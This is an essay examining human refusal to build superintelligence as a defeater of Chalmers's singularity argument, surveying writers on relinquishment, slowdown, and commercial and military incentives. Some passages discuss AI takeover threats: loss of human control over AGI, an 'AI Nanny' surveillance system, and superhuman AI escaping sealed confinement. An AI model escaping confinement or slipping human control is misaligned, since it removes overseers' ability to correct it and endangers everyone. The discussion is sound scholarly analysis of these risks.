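# Human unwillingness to build superintelligence as a defeater of the singularity argument

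## Chalmers's argument and where human unwillingness enters it

The singularity argument is a philosophical argument that machines will far surpass human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good gave its core reasoning in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and many writers now call it the singularity. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the reasoning as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise they rejected. He concluded that superintelligent machines will exist within centuries unless something keeps their makers from using the abilities they have.

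A human decision could be a defeater. People might become able to build machines more intelligent than themselves but choose not to, because they think it too dangerous or simply do not want the result. Some writers think people may well decline. Others expect commercial and military incentives to overcome reluctance, and still others hold that a refusal would delay superintelligence without preventing it. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle, but he gave human refusal only a few sentences and did not specify who would have to refuse or for how long.

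### The premises and their time clauses

Chalmers's argument uses three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is further still beyond human level. Chalmers suggests a gap at least as large as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether such machines would be conscious or would understand anything in a deeper sense.

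1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of these periods, which he treats as "within centuries" with an extra century or so allowed. He deliberately chose slow figures. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, whereas Chalmers wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Because his periods are so long, a refusal that paused development for twenty or even fifty years would not falsify the forecast.

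Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close emulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. The second premise rests on an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is a plausible example, since people who reach AI with a learning algorithm can then improve the algorithm.

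The third premise is Good's reasoning stated as a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every system AIₙ in the series can create a successor AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ, enough steps lead to AI++. The key assumption is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. He regards this as the most promising place for an opponent to attack.

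All of these arguments concern what people or machines will be *able* to do. The brain argument, for instance, includes the premise that we will have the capacity to emulate a brain, which leaves open whether anyone will do it. Chalmers uses the qualification "absent defeaters" to move from "can" to "will", and he needs it again at every step from AI₀ upwards.

### What a defeater is

A defeater, as Chalmers stipulates, is whatever keeps intelligent systems, people or machines, from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". He explains the thought behind this in a footnote. Someone who has the capacity to do a thing, is sufficiently motivated to do it and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. In symbols:

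capacity ∧ motivation ∧ favourable circumstances → action

If an actor has the capacity to build AI+ and does not build it, either the actor lacked the motivation or the circumstances were unfavourable. Chalmers therefore divides defeaters into motivational and situational ones. He admits that the line between situational defeaters and a lack of capacity is blurry, since a shortage of resources could count as either.

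Chalmers also warns against a looser definition. If a defeater were anything that would prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. On the narrower definition, the premises can be false even if no defeater occurs. Human intelligence might be close to an upper limit, or each generation of machines might improve on the last by less and less, so that nobody has the capacity to build superintelligence.

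Refusal works differently. Imagine that every country gave up AI research and kept to that decision for a thousand years. All three premises could still be true, and so could the conclusion, because each holds only in the absence of defeaters. The casualty would be the plain forecast that AI++ will exist. Human unwillingness therefore bears on the step from the conditional conclusion to the forecast, and a rough formula shows where:

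P(AI++ within centuries) ≈ P(the capacity develops) × P(no lasting defeater, given the capacity)

Most of Chalmers's case for the singularity is about the first factor. For the second, he gives a ranking but no number. He does, however, put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, without the qualification "absent defeaters", so he must have given scientific failure and defeaters of every kind, taken together, less than an even chance of preventing it by then.

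### Chalmers on motives and circumstances

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to a singularity into three groups. Structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns, prevent any capacity from amplifying itself in the way the argument needs. With correlation obstacles, machines might keep getting better at programming, for example, without getting better at science or anything else people care about. With manifestation obstacles, the capacities exist but go unused. Defeaters make up this last group, which he is inclined to think is the most serious.

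Chalmers mentions three situational defeaters: global war, an accident with nanotechnology and limits on resources. He does not rule out the disasters, but resources worry him less because foreseeable energy supplies will probably suffice for many generations of AI+, and such systems would be likely to find more.

Chalmers names disinclination and active prevention as motivational defeaters. Disinclination means that people who are able to build AI or AI+ do not do so because they do not want to. He thinks it possible that "as the event draws closer, most humans will be disinclined" to create it. Active prevention means that some people stop others who are willing. He lists legal, financial and military means, but doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. Either kind of defeater can arise on the way to AI, from AI to AI+, or from AI+ to AI++.

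People can stop the work directly until the first AI+ is built, because until then they are the builders, perhaps with help from human-level machines. In the argument, machines then design machines, so human unwillingness has to act indirectly, through the way people design, instruct or restrain them. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors themselves. *Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012) describes a machine with no attachment to a self, which would have no reason to reproduce or modify itself.

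Chalmers writes, "I think the most likely defeaters are motivational," but adds that it is "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters. These claims are compatible because the first only ranks possible defeaters against one another. He also gives some reasons to doubt that motivational defeaters would hold: a single AI+ that valued creating greater AI+ might be enough to restart the process, and an audience at the West Point military academy did not expect the US government to attempt prevention. In his view, opponents of the singularity should say which obstacle they are relying on, and proponents need to argue that it will not arise.

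### What it would mean for humanity to refuse

The footnote on capacities refers to "someone" who can do a thing and wants to, but humanity is not a "someone" in this sense because it has no single will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* notes that philosophers who work on group attitudes widely accept that a group's attitude is not simply the sum of what its members think. "Humans choose not to build superintelligence" can therefore describe several quite different situations.

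Human unwillingness could mean that nobody wants to build AI+. That would certainly be enough to prevent AI+, but one well-funded enthusiast would make it false. It could mean that most people do not want to build AI+, which is how Chalmers puts the point. It could mean that no capable actor wants to, meaning no company, state or group with the money, computing power and skill to build AI+ at a given time. Or it could mean that some body with authority over the capable actors has made a binding decision, such as a law or a treaty, regardless of what each of them would have preferred.

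Suppose that in some year five organisations, three companies and two governments, are able to build AI+. AI+ arrives if any one of them builds it, even if nine people in ten are opposed, and does not arrive that year if all five hold back, even if nine in ten are eager for it. Majority opposition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to stop the building. Public opinion matters through its effect on the five organisations, for instance when voters elect a government that legislates or when engineers will not take the jobs. The number of capable organisations will also change. If the cost of building AI+ falls, actors who were never party to the original restraint will become able to build it, and their motives will matter too.

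It is also hard to say what the five themselves want. The head of a company may sincerely wish that nobody would build AI+ and still build it, because a rival will otherwise build it first. This company is not disinclined in the sense that matters for the argument, because disinclination is a defeater only if capable actors act on it.

If a majority forbids the work and a willing minority obeys only because it has to, Chalmers would call this active prevention, which he classifies as a motivational defeater. That classification is a little odd. A company might have the engineers and the will to build AI+ but be unable to get computer chips because a treaty forbids anyone to sell them to it. The company has the motivation, and its circumstances stop it, as they would in a power shortage. Prevention still counts as motivational because Chalmers's definition covers a contrary motivation as well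 as a missing one, and it does not require that the motive belong to the would-be builder.

A ban on AI+ would combine disinclination and prevention, which matters more than how the ban is labelled. It would be disinclination for the actors who sincerely voted for it and prevention for those who would otherwise have built AI+. Chalmers's first illustration also combines the two, since he imagines that we might decide a singularity would be bad and then prevent the research that leads to it. *The Singularity: A Reply*, published two years later, restates the argument and describes motivational defeaters as "disinterest or deciding not to create successor systems", without mentioning prevention. In practice, prevention could hardly be avoided unless every capable actor happened to be reluctant at the same time.

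In the more recent *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the collective side explicit. They list ways humanity might survive the arrival of very powerful AI, including a "cultural plateau", in which humanity bans the research that would lead to it. They say this requires the relevant decision-makers to be convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, to judge that the risks outweigh the benefits, and to coordinate well enough to overcome the temptation each has to carry on while the others stop. The ban must also be an equilibrium, meaning that it holds under the pressures the parties still feel after agreeing to it.

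It is also difficult to decide exactly what to ban. Cappelen and colleagues consider three bans of increasing severity. Governments could permit existing systems and forbid more powerful ones, but the line between the two would be fuzzy. They could forbid all machine learning, on the grounds that its optimisation algorithms are the source of the danger. Or they could forbid artificial computation altogether, for example by outlawing programming languages. The milder bans would require people to give up less but would be harder to police, and a refusal aimed only at AI+ and AI++ would be one of the milder ones.

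Between a general feeling of unease and a defeater in the full sense there are, then, four steps.

1. Reluctance in public opinion: many or most people would rather that nobody built AI+ or AI++.
2. Reluctance among capable actors: those who could build it would rather not, at least if the others also abstain.
3. A binding decision: a law, treaty or other rule settles the matter for everyone capable of building, including the unwilling.
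4. A decision kept for as long as needed: the rule survives changes of government, falling costs and the arrival of new capable actors.

Each of the four steps needs its own evidence. An opinion poll, for example, can establish that the public is reluctant without supporting the other three. The steps also need not happen in order. Cappelen and colleagues describe a version in which those in power ban further development because it threatens a status quo that favours them, and such a ban could begin without any public reluctance.

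How long a refusal needs to last depends on the claim at stake. To falsify the forecast that AI++ will exist within centuries, it has to last for centuries. Cappelen and colleagues require a longer one, because they ask what would protect humanity for some thousands of years. They note that none of the precedents they cite, such as the retreat from airships after the Hindenburg disaster, has shaped a technology for nearly that long. A thirty-year refusal could matter a great deal to the people alive during it, but it would not be a defeater by either standard.

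### The symposium of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* followed Chalmers's 2010 paper with a symposium of twenty-six contributions by philosophers, AI researchers and others. Human refusal played a small part. Chalmers counted about seven contributors as wholehearted sceptics, and the objections he reports from them are mostly about capacity. They hold that intelligence needs a body or a culture, that brains are too complex to emulate, or that no method of improvement can continue forever. In *Introduction*, the guest editor, Awret (2012), contrasts Shanahan, who entertained motivational defeaters, with the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the writer Pamela McCorduck, who thought "structural defeaters" more likely. That phrase is a slip in the original paper's terms, because a structural obstacle means the capacity is missing, while a defeater applies only if the capacity exists.

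In one contribution, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that people might build an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would stop all further attempts at AI+, either permanently or until humanity understood the risks better. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted that it would work. A nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so an ordinary system one level higher would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready. A coordinated worldwide project might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could undo it. The nanny would also be AI+ itself, so people following the proposal could refuse only to build later systems.

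Chalmers's exchange with the philosopher Jesse Prinz bears most directly on defeaters. Prinz argued that the prospects of AI++ depend on how likely a defeater is. He started from the simulation argument, which holds that if advanced civilisations run many simulated worlds, we probably live in one. If so, our superintelligent creators would be likely to destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them, and a defeater would be predictable. Prinz added that humanity might destroy itself first through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers disputed the first argument because he thought most simulations would run unobserved and pose little danger to their creators. He answered the second with "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was content with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

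Both of Prinz's catastrophes are situational, but the reply would work equally well against someone who expected people to refuse to build AI++. It protects the argument by no longer predicting that AI++ will exist. Such a prediction requires a separate estimate of how likely the defeaters are, which Chalmers did not attempt in 2010 or 2012. When discussing proposals to confine AI+ to a sealed computer system, however, he called it "probably inevitable" that someone will produce an AI+ outside such confinement as technology progresses. This is hard to reconcile with the view that motives are the most likely obstacle, unless he thought even that obstacle was not very likely.

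As of December 2026, AI systems can do much of the work of skilled programmers and mathematicians, though they still fail at many jobs that human professionals do routinely. Humans have therefore already made much of the progress needed for AI in Chalmers's sense, and it is too late to refuse that progress. They can still refuse to build AI+ across the whole range of human abilities, and AI++ after it.

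## The view that people may well decline to build it

Chalmers raised the possibility of human refusal without arguing that it would happen. Four other writers have examined it in more detail. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a magazine essay about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots. He called for "relinquishment", which means giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous and, where necessary, the search for the knowledge behind them. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) to answer people who feared AI but thought it pointless to try to slow it. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI governance, describes how often people have delayed or dropped promising technologies. *Keep the Future Human* (2025)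 has the most detailed plan for what to give up and what to keep. Its author, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

Their arguments overlap enough to combine into one:

1. That people can build something does not show that they will.
2. AI+ would endanger the people who build it as well as everyone else.
3. People avoid what they see as dangerous to themselves.
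4. People can get most of what they want from AI without AI+, using systems that fall short of it or lack some of its properties.
5. So a refusal to build AI+ is a live outcome.

The conclusion claims only that refusal is likely enough to take seriously. The second premise concerns the danger itself, while the third concerns the danger people see, so the argument works only if people recognise the danger before they build superintelligence.

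### Recommending refusal and predicting it

Someone can think that people should decline to build AI+ and still expect them to build it. Only a prediction about what people will do bears directly on whether there will be a defeater, and these authors mostly recommend declining rather than predict that people will decline.

| Author | Recommendation | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Relinquish the most dangerous technologies | Undecided: hopeful about human caring, discouraged by the nuclear record |
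| Grace | Probably try to slow some AI research, and at least consider it | Broad efforts would slow AI, but probably not prevent it for ever |
| Maas | Study restraint and keep it as a backup strategy | Past restraint is commoner than people think, but AI is a hard case |
| Aguirre | Do not build AGI or superintelligence until people can control them | Companies will build them on the present course, though people could still stop it |

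None of the four predicts a refusal that lasts for centuries. Chalmers came closer when he mentioned growing disinclination, but only as a possibility. A passionate recommendation can even be mild evidence against the prediction, since Aguirre would have had little reason to write a long plea for stopping if he had expected companies and governments to stop anyway. But people's choices depend partly on what others urge them to do, so the recommendations could help bring about a refusal.

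### Why ability need not lead to use

Grace quotes a careful statement of the opposite intuition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture". Bostrom suggests that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If he is right, declining to build one technology while research in general continues would only delay it.

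She replies that the world pursues very few of the technologies it could. Most possible machines are worthless, and nobody makes them. Even valuable ones can wait a long time. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody tried hard to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. That may be so, but neglecting a technology is different from refusing to build it, and people neglected penicillin only for a time before developing it.

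Maas considers deliberate restraint as well as neglect, and he thinks a bias in the historical record makes people too pessimistic about restraint. Dangerous weapons that states built are much better known than those they considered and dropped. Later observers also tend to assume that a project abandoned because of its risks could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to finish it. Both errors make restraint look rarer than it was. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases, but says many of them need much more analysis.

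Correcting this bias should make anyone less sure that states and companies always build what they can. Maas accepts that this lesson applies less to AI. Past projects were easier to drop if they needed long, uncertain development with nothing to sell in the meantime, if one institution owned them, or if the public disliked them. He judged these features absent or weaker in AI. I think the first difference matters most, because a company that earns money from each intermediate system has a reason to build the next one even if it has no interest in AI+.

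### Whether builders would endanger themselves

Much depends on whether the danger would reach the builders, because people who risked only other people's lives would have less reason to stop. Aguirre argues that it would reach them. By "AGI" he means a system that can do essentially all human intellectual work at or above the level of top experts, without supervision, which is roughly AI+. Companies and states want AGI because they expect it to give them power, but Aguirre thinks it would take power from them.

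Part of his case is about control. He cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds, roughly, that a controller needs as many controls as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff work a hundred times faster than the executive. With superintelligence the mismatch would be far greater. He admits that mathematicians have vetted the formal results less thoroughly than they would a theorem in pure mathematics. The law also leaves some room for doubt, since an owner may care about only a few outcomes and not need to control everything else.

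The other part applies even if the machine is perfectly obedient. Rival states, some of them nuclear-armed, would see it as a weapon that could disempower them and would have strong reasons to steal or destroy it. Aguirre therefore thinks the builder is in danger whether or not the machine obeys.

The more dangerous AI+ looks, the more people will decline to build it. Grace compares the extreme case to eating sand, which almost nobody does, even without a treaty, because it is in hardly anyone's interest and people know this. If AI+ were as plainly bad for its makers, accurate information would stop most of them. But she grants that few people are so pessimistic. In the surveys she mentions, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent.

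A simple calculation shows what a figure like that implies. Suppose a builder expects a gain *G* if AI+ goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability *p*, and suppose nobody else will build it. Declining is better only if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, that is, *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

A builder who counts the loss as ten times the gain should decline once the risk passes about 9 per cent, while one who counts it as three times the gain should accept any risk below 25 per cent. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about building. A builder who counts only one life will set the loss, *L*, much lower than one who counts everybody's.

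Some people also hope that AI will save their own lives. Grace notes that for someone who expects advanced AI to bring very long life, a delay could mean dying just before it comes. Joy had read that his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200. When Joy shared his worries, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

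### Whether people would see the danger in time

Gradual change is a problem for the third premise. Joy observed that a series of small advances, each sensible, can add up to great power and great danger. If AI+ arrives this way, people may never face a clear choice about whether to build it. Aguirre describes a similar process among users. A chief executive whose AI system keeps giving good advice will hand over more and more decisions, until the executive is only clicking "yes".

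Joy also doubted that the human species acts on an instinct for self-preservation, even though individuals plainly have one. He thought that governments and citizens had increased the danger of nuclear weapons by deceiving themselves and one another about them. He did find one encouraging precedent in the American decision to give up biological weapons. The United States reasoned that such weapons are hard to create but easy for others to copy, so inventing them would make the country less safe.

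Grace is more confident that people can come to see the danger. She reports little trouble explaining it to strangers, including taxi drivers, and to her therapist. She suspects that the sceptics who are hardest to persuade are intellectuals who already move in circles close to the debate. Her evidence comes mostly from conversations, and a driver can easily agree with a passenger without being convinced. She also says that people who accept the argument often have not changed what they do.

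Each year without a disaster gives people a reason to discount the warnings. The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, used this reasoning in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), a criticism of the AI company Anthropic. It pointed out that AI had spread for three years since a 2023 open letter called for a pause, and humans were still around. This is weak evidence about AI+, which nobody had built in those years, but people tend to notice this kind of evidence.

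### Getting the benefits without AI+

Joy thought people could want less. He wrote that material needs have a limit and that near-immortality is not the only ideal worth pursuing. Aguirre asks for a smaller sacrifice, because he thinks people can get almost everything they want from "Tool AI", systems that extend what people can do and stay under their control. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for the language model GPT-4. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could drive 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained a larger one.

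He concedes that waiting would delay cures for every disease, and he calls this a real drawback. But he argues that people can still build AGI later if they learn to do it safely, whereas a fatal mistake would be permanent.

But the public and the companies want different things. As Aguirre himself explains, better tools would make workers more productive, but only AGI could replace them one for one, which is why companies are pursuing it. For a company that wants to replace its workers, tools are a poor substitute for AGI, unless the company also believes that it would lose control of AGI and never keep the profits. For companies, then, the fourth premise depends on the second.

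### Where to draw the line

Aguirre proposes forgoing systems that have all three of these properties to a high degree: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). This would still allow self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and very capable systems that only answer questions, which are general and intelligent but passive. He wants much more care, though, with systems that combine two of the properties.

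To discourage developers from combining all three properties, the law would make them strictly liable for any system that did so, meaning liable for harm without proof of fault. In some cases they would also face personal criminal liability. Developers who could show that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would get a "safe harbour" with ordinary liability. As a backstop, governments would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and the rate at 10²⁰ operations a second. He aims the caps mainly at superintelligence, because a cap would have to be very low to rule out AGI.

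Chalmers defines AI+ by intelligence alone, so a passive system that outperformed every human at every intellectual task would be AI+ and might still qualify as a tool. If its users asked it to design a better system and then built that system, the series of ever more intelligent machines could continue, with people carrying out each step. Even if people built only tools, they would have to decline to use some of the tools' designs to stop the series.

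Tools also tend to move towards the line as they improve. Aguirre says in a note that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to keep a very general and capable system from becoming autonomous. His table of missing abilities makes autonomy look especially easy to add. He gives a 90 per cent chance that developers can bring the ability to act on goals up to human level by combining current methods with other known techniques, and he notes that a software wrapper can already turn a language model into an agent. A customer might therefore turn a system that was released as a tool into something else.

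The caps would also weaken over time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable systems, after five years a fixed cap would allow systems that would have needed about a hundred times as much computation at the start. To keep the cap equally strict for ten years, governments would have to lower it from 10²⁷ operations to about 10²³, well below the 2 × 10²⁵ he gives for GPT-4. The rules would then cover more and more ordinary computers.

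Joy described the general problem in 2000, when he wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work gets harder to tell from legitimate work. Aguirre's best answer is to put the burden of proof on developers. Regulators would not need a sharp definition of a dangerous system if every developer near the line between permitted and forbidden systems had to demonstrate safety first. Ideally the developer would give a mathematical proof, for example that a human can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. It is not yet known whether they can do the same for large AI systems, and where the line falls would depend on the answer.

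### Treating a difficult thing as impossible

Grace wrote mainly for people who would have welcomed slower AI progress but had dismissed it as hopeless. Many of them had spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence, which is also extremely hard, and she asked them to be equally ambitious about slowing progress.

She suspects that they treat any force above zero as overwhelming. They count a delay to AI as no time at all if it cannot last for ever, and a regulation as worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. The mistake is to go from "this would not work completely" to "this would not work". She calls the accompanying mood a "can't do attitude" and compares it to that of a friend who is invited to the beach and finds a new obstacle, such as a package that is due or the wind, whenever someone removes the last one.

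This attitude can be self-fulfilling, although she leaves this step implicit. Restraint has to be organised, and people who think it hopeless will not organise it. If most worried people reason this way, nobody tries, and the failure then looks like proof that they were right. Aguirre makes the charge more bluntly, calling the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate".

The point is sound, but success requires more than effort. It also supports a slowdown better than it supports a defeater. Grace counts partial success as success, since safety researchers could use the extra time even if huge efforts produced a delay of only a couple of years. Her best link between a short delay and a lasting refusal is that one year might give the public time to change its mind and allow further delay.

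### Whether the unwilling are the people who decide

The main objection to the whole view is that even if most people came to fear AI+, they would not be the ones building it. Aguirre's own account of the builders supports this objection. Companies see a chance to capture part of what the world now pays for human labour. He believes military and intelligence leaders ask in private how to get AGI first. Each participant also expects to be the best steward of the power AGI would bring.

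Those who think refusal is possible reply that the people deciding whether to build superintelligence would be risking their own lives too. Grace guesses that persuading the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she says she has little evidence for this. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have already signed a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be "good for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, as the writer Robin Sloan records in *The architecture of a pause* (2026). But the leaders who signed the statement went on building AI. If a rival will build AI+ anyway, fear of death gives them more reason to want a general halt than to stop first.

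Public opinion gives politicians a further reason to act. Aguirre cites large majorities in favour of slower and more careful development, but their influence on a government depends on how strongly voters feel. Grace thought in 2022 that most people needed little convincing that there was a problem but did not seem to consider it the most pressing one.

Liability could change executives' motives more directly, because a director who faces prison has something to lose even without human extinction. The threat is mostly hypothetical at present because legislators would have to create it, and Aguirre complains that companies say they favour reasonable regulation and then oppose nearly every particular proposal. Personal liability would also do little to restrain a government that wanted AI+ for its own armed forces.

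For that reason his plan treats companies and major powers differently. Governments would stop the companies, but the United States and China would each have to decide independently not to build superintelligence, and only then sign an agreement to reassure each other. In Chalmers's terms, this is active prevention for companies and disinclination for the two states. Aguirre defends this order by observing that militaries have chosen not to breed armies of cloned soldiers, although they probably could. He admits that attempts to prevent a major power from developing something it strongly wanted have a poor record. He thinks the political and social will to make that choice is missing, and he expects it to come from either a great deal of public persuasion or a serious disaster caused by AI.

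## The view that commercial and military incentives will prevail

Aguirre hopes that persuasion or a disaster will make companies and governments willing to stop. Other writers expect money and power to matter more. Their argument requires only that the few organisations able to build AI+ will keep finding the next system worth having, whether or not people in general want it.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, apply this thought directly to Chalmers. The three philosophers accept that motivational defeaters are possible but think them unlikely to prevent superintelligence permanently. Their argument is short:

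1. Companies and states have strong business and military reasons to develop more and more sophisticated AI.
2. Competition presses them to do so before anyone else.
3. No global organisation has the power to enforce a permanent ban.
4. So disinclination and active prevention are likely to be "local and temporary".

This is weaker than saying AI+ is inevitable. A temporary refusal could still last for decades, and a world body with real enforcement powers would make the third premise false. But Chalmers left open how likely defeaters were, and this argument gives a reason to think lasting motivational ones are improbable.

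### Arguments that AI+ is inevitable

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

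That "someone else" must be beyond the reach of the law or willing to break it. A ban in one country leaves such people free to act. If all governments were as frightened as Vinge imagined, only a private group working in secret would remain, and its chances would depend on how much money and equipment AI+ required.

Vinge also expected competition to defeat a milder restraint, which was to build superhuman machines but bind them with safety rules. He thought rules strict enough to make such a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would favour the dangerous version. If he was right, Aguirre's tools would lose customers to less restricted systems wherever the law allowed both.

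In *Promise and Peril*, his reply to Joy, Ray Kurzweil (2000) shared many of Joy's fears but thought that in a competitive world relinquishing technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". It would also mean telling people with cancer that nobody would develop their treatment. He did not think anyone could cancel a field like nanotechnology, because it came from a trend towards smaller parts in all of technology and from many separate projects. He thought a ban would push the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people.

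But Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop physical entities that can copy themselves in a natural environment, which would leave them free to make almost everything else. So he disagreed with Joy about how much to give up, and he evidently thought people could resist an economic incentive if the restriction was narrow enough. If most of the profit in AI came from systems well short of AI+, a refusal to build AI+ would be consistent with his view.

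The technological completion conjecture, which Grace disputes, is more general because it covers technology as a whole. Bostrom put it forward in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and later in *Superintelligence*. If AI+ were the only technology people refused to build, cheaper computing and better knowledge of the brain would keep reducing the work needed to build it until only a small effort remained.

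Bostrom's conjecture does not explain who would make that effort or why. People might also learn exactly how to build a superintelligence but not build one, and they would still have the capability in Chalmers's sense. Without the kind of incentives that Vinge and Kurzweil describe, the conjecture does not show that people would use that capability.

*The future of AI is already written* (2025), by the start-up Mechanize, contains the most sweeping version of this view. Mechanize compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which people can delay but not stop by banning some technologies and promoting others. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now.

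Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago points out that the company's stated purpose is "the full automation of the economy". Its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu told the *New York Times* that the company wanted to bring this about as fast as possible, as reported in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*. Drago, who also co-founded a start-up, thinks Mechanize is telling people that they cannot beat automation and might as well join in. He rejects total determinism and believes that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

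Mechanize is an interested party, but it may still be right. It acknowledges two cases that seem to count against its view, that people stopped human cloning worldwide and nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but maintains that humanity has far less control than they suggest. A defender could say that the incentives were weak in both cases, because cloning people would not have made anyone much money and other fuels could replace nuclear power. That may be true, but someone who explains every refusal this way is not predicting anything. To make the view testable, its supporters would have to identify the strong incentives beforehand, by the money and military advantage at stake, and predict no lasting refusal where they are strongest.

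In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes. This fairly describes the dispute between Mechanize and Drago. How much people stand to gain from AI is more a factual question, although their beliefs about inevitability also affect the answer. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes a "collective fatalism" among people in the AI industry, who assume that someone will eventually invent whatever can be invented (Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, 2026). An engineer who believes this has less reason to hold back, because the danger will seem much the same whether or not they do.

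### How the commercial incentive works

A company can move towards AI+ without aiming at it. It only has to improve its current system, sell the improvement and use the proceeds to make the next one.

Each improvement earns money because the new system can do work that customers previously needed people for or could not get done at all. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave programming as an example in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), writing that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. AI developers have therefore had something to sell at every stage, and Maas thought that having something to sell makes a project harder to drop.

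Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row, is preparing to sell shares to the public and claims a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion. That is the revenue a company would earn if it won every possible customer. If the figure is annual, as such figures usually are, it equals about a quarter of the world's yearly economic output. A company could hope for sales on that scale only by replacing human work across much of the economy.

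Most of the profit would go to a small number of people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei thought it not much of a stretch to imagine AI developers, chip makers and perhaps the companies that build products on AI taking in about $3 trillion a year, being valued at about $30 trillion, and producing personal fortunes well into the trillions. He also wrote that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Personal greed therefore doesn't explain their behaviour well, but even a company with generous owners needs revenue to pay for its computers.

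Most of the possible harm, by contrast, would fall on people outside the company. Suppose that a new system has a 99 per cent chance of earning its developer $100 billion and a 1 per cent chance of doing $50 trillion of damage to the rest of the world. The expected damage is $500 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, against an expected gain of $99 billion. The developer can therefore expect to profit by going ahead, even though the expected damage is about five times its expected gain.

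Capital that investors have already committed adds to the pressure. A company that has paid for its data centres can train the next model more cheaply than one that has not, so past spending affects the decision in practice, although in principle it should not because nobody can recover it. Lenders also want their interest, and shareholders who bought at a high price want the growth they paid for.

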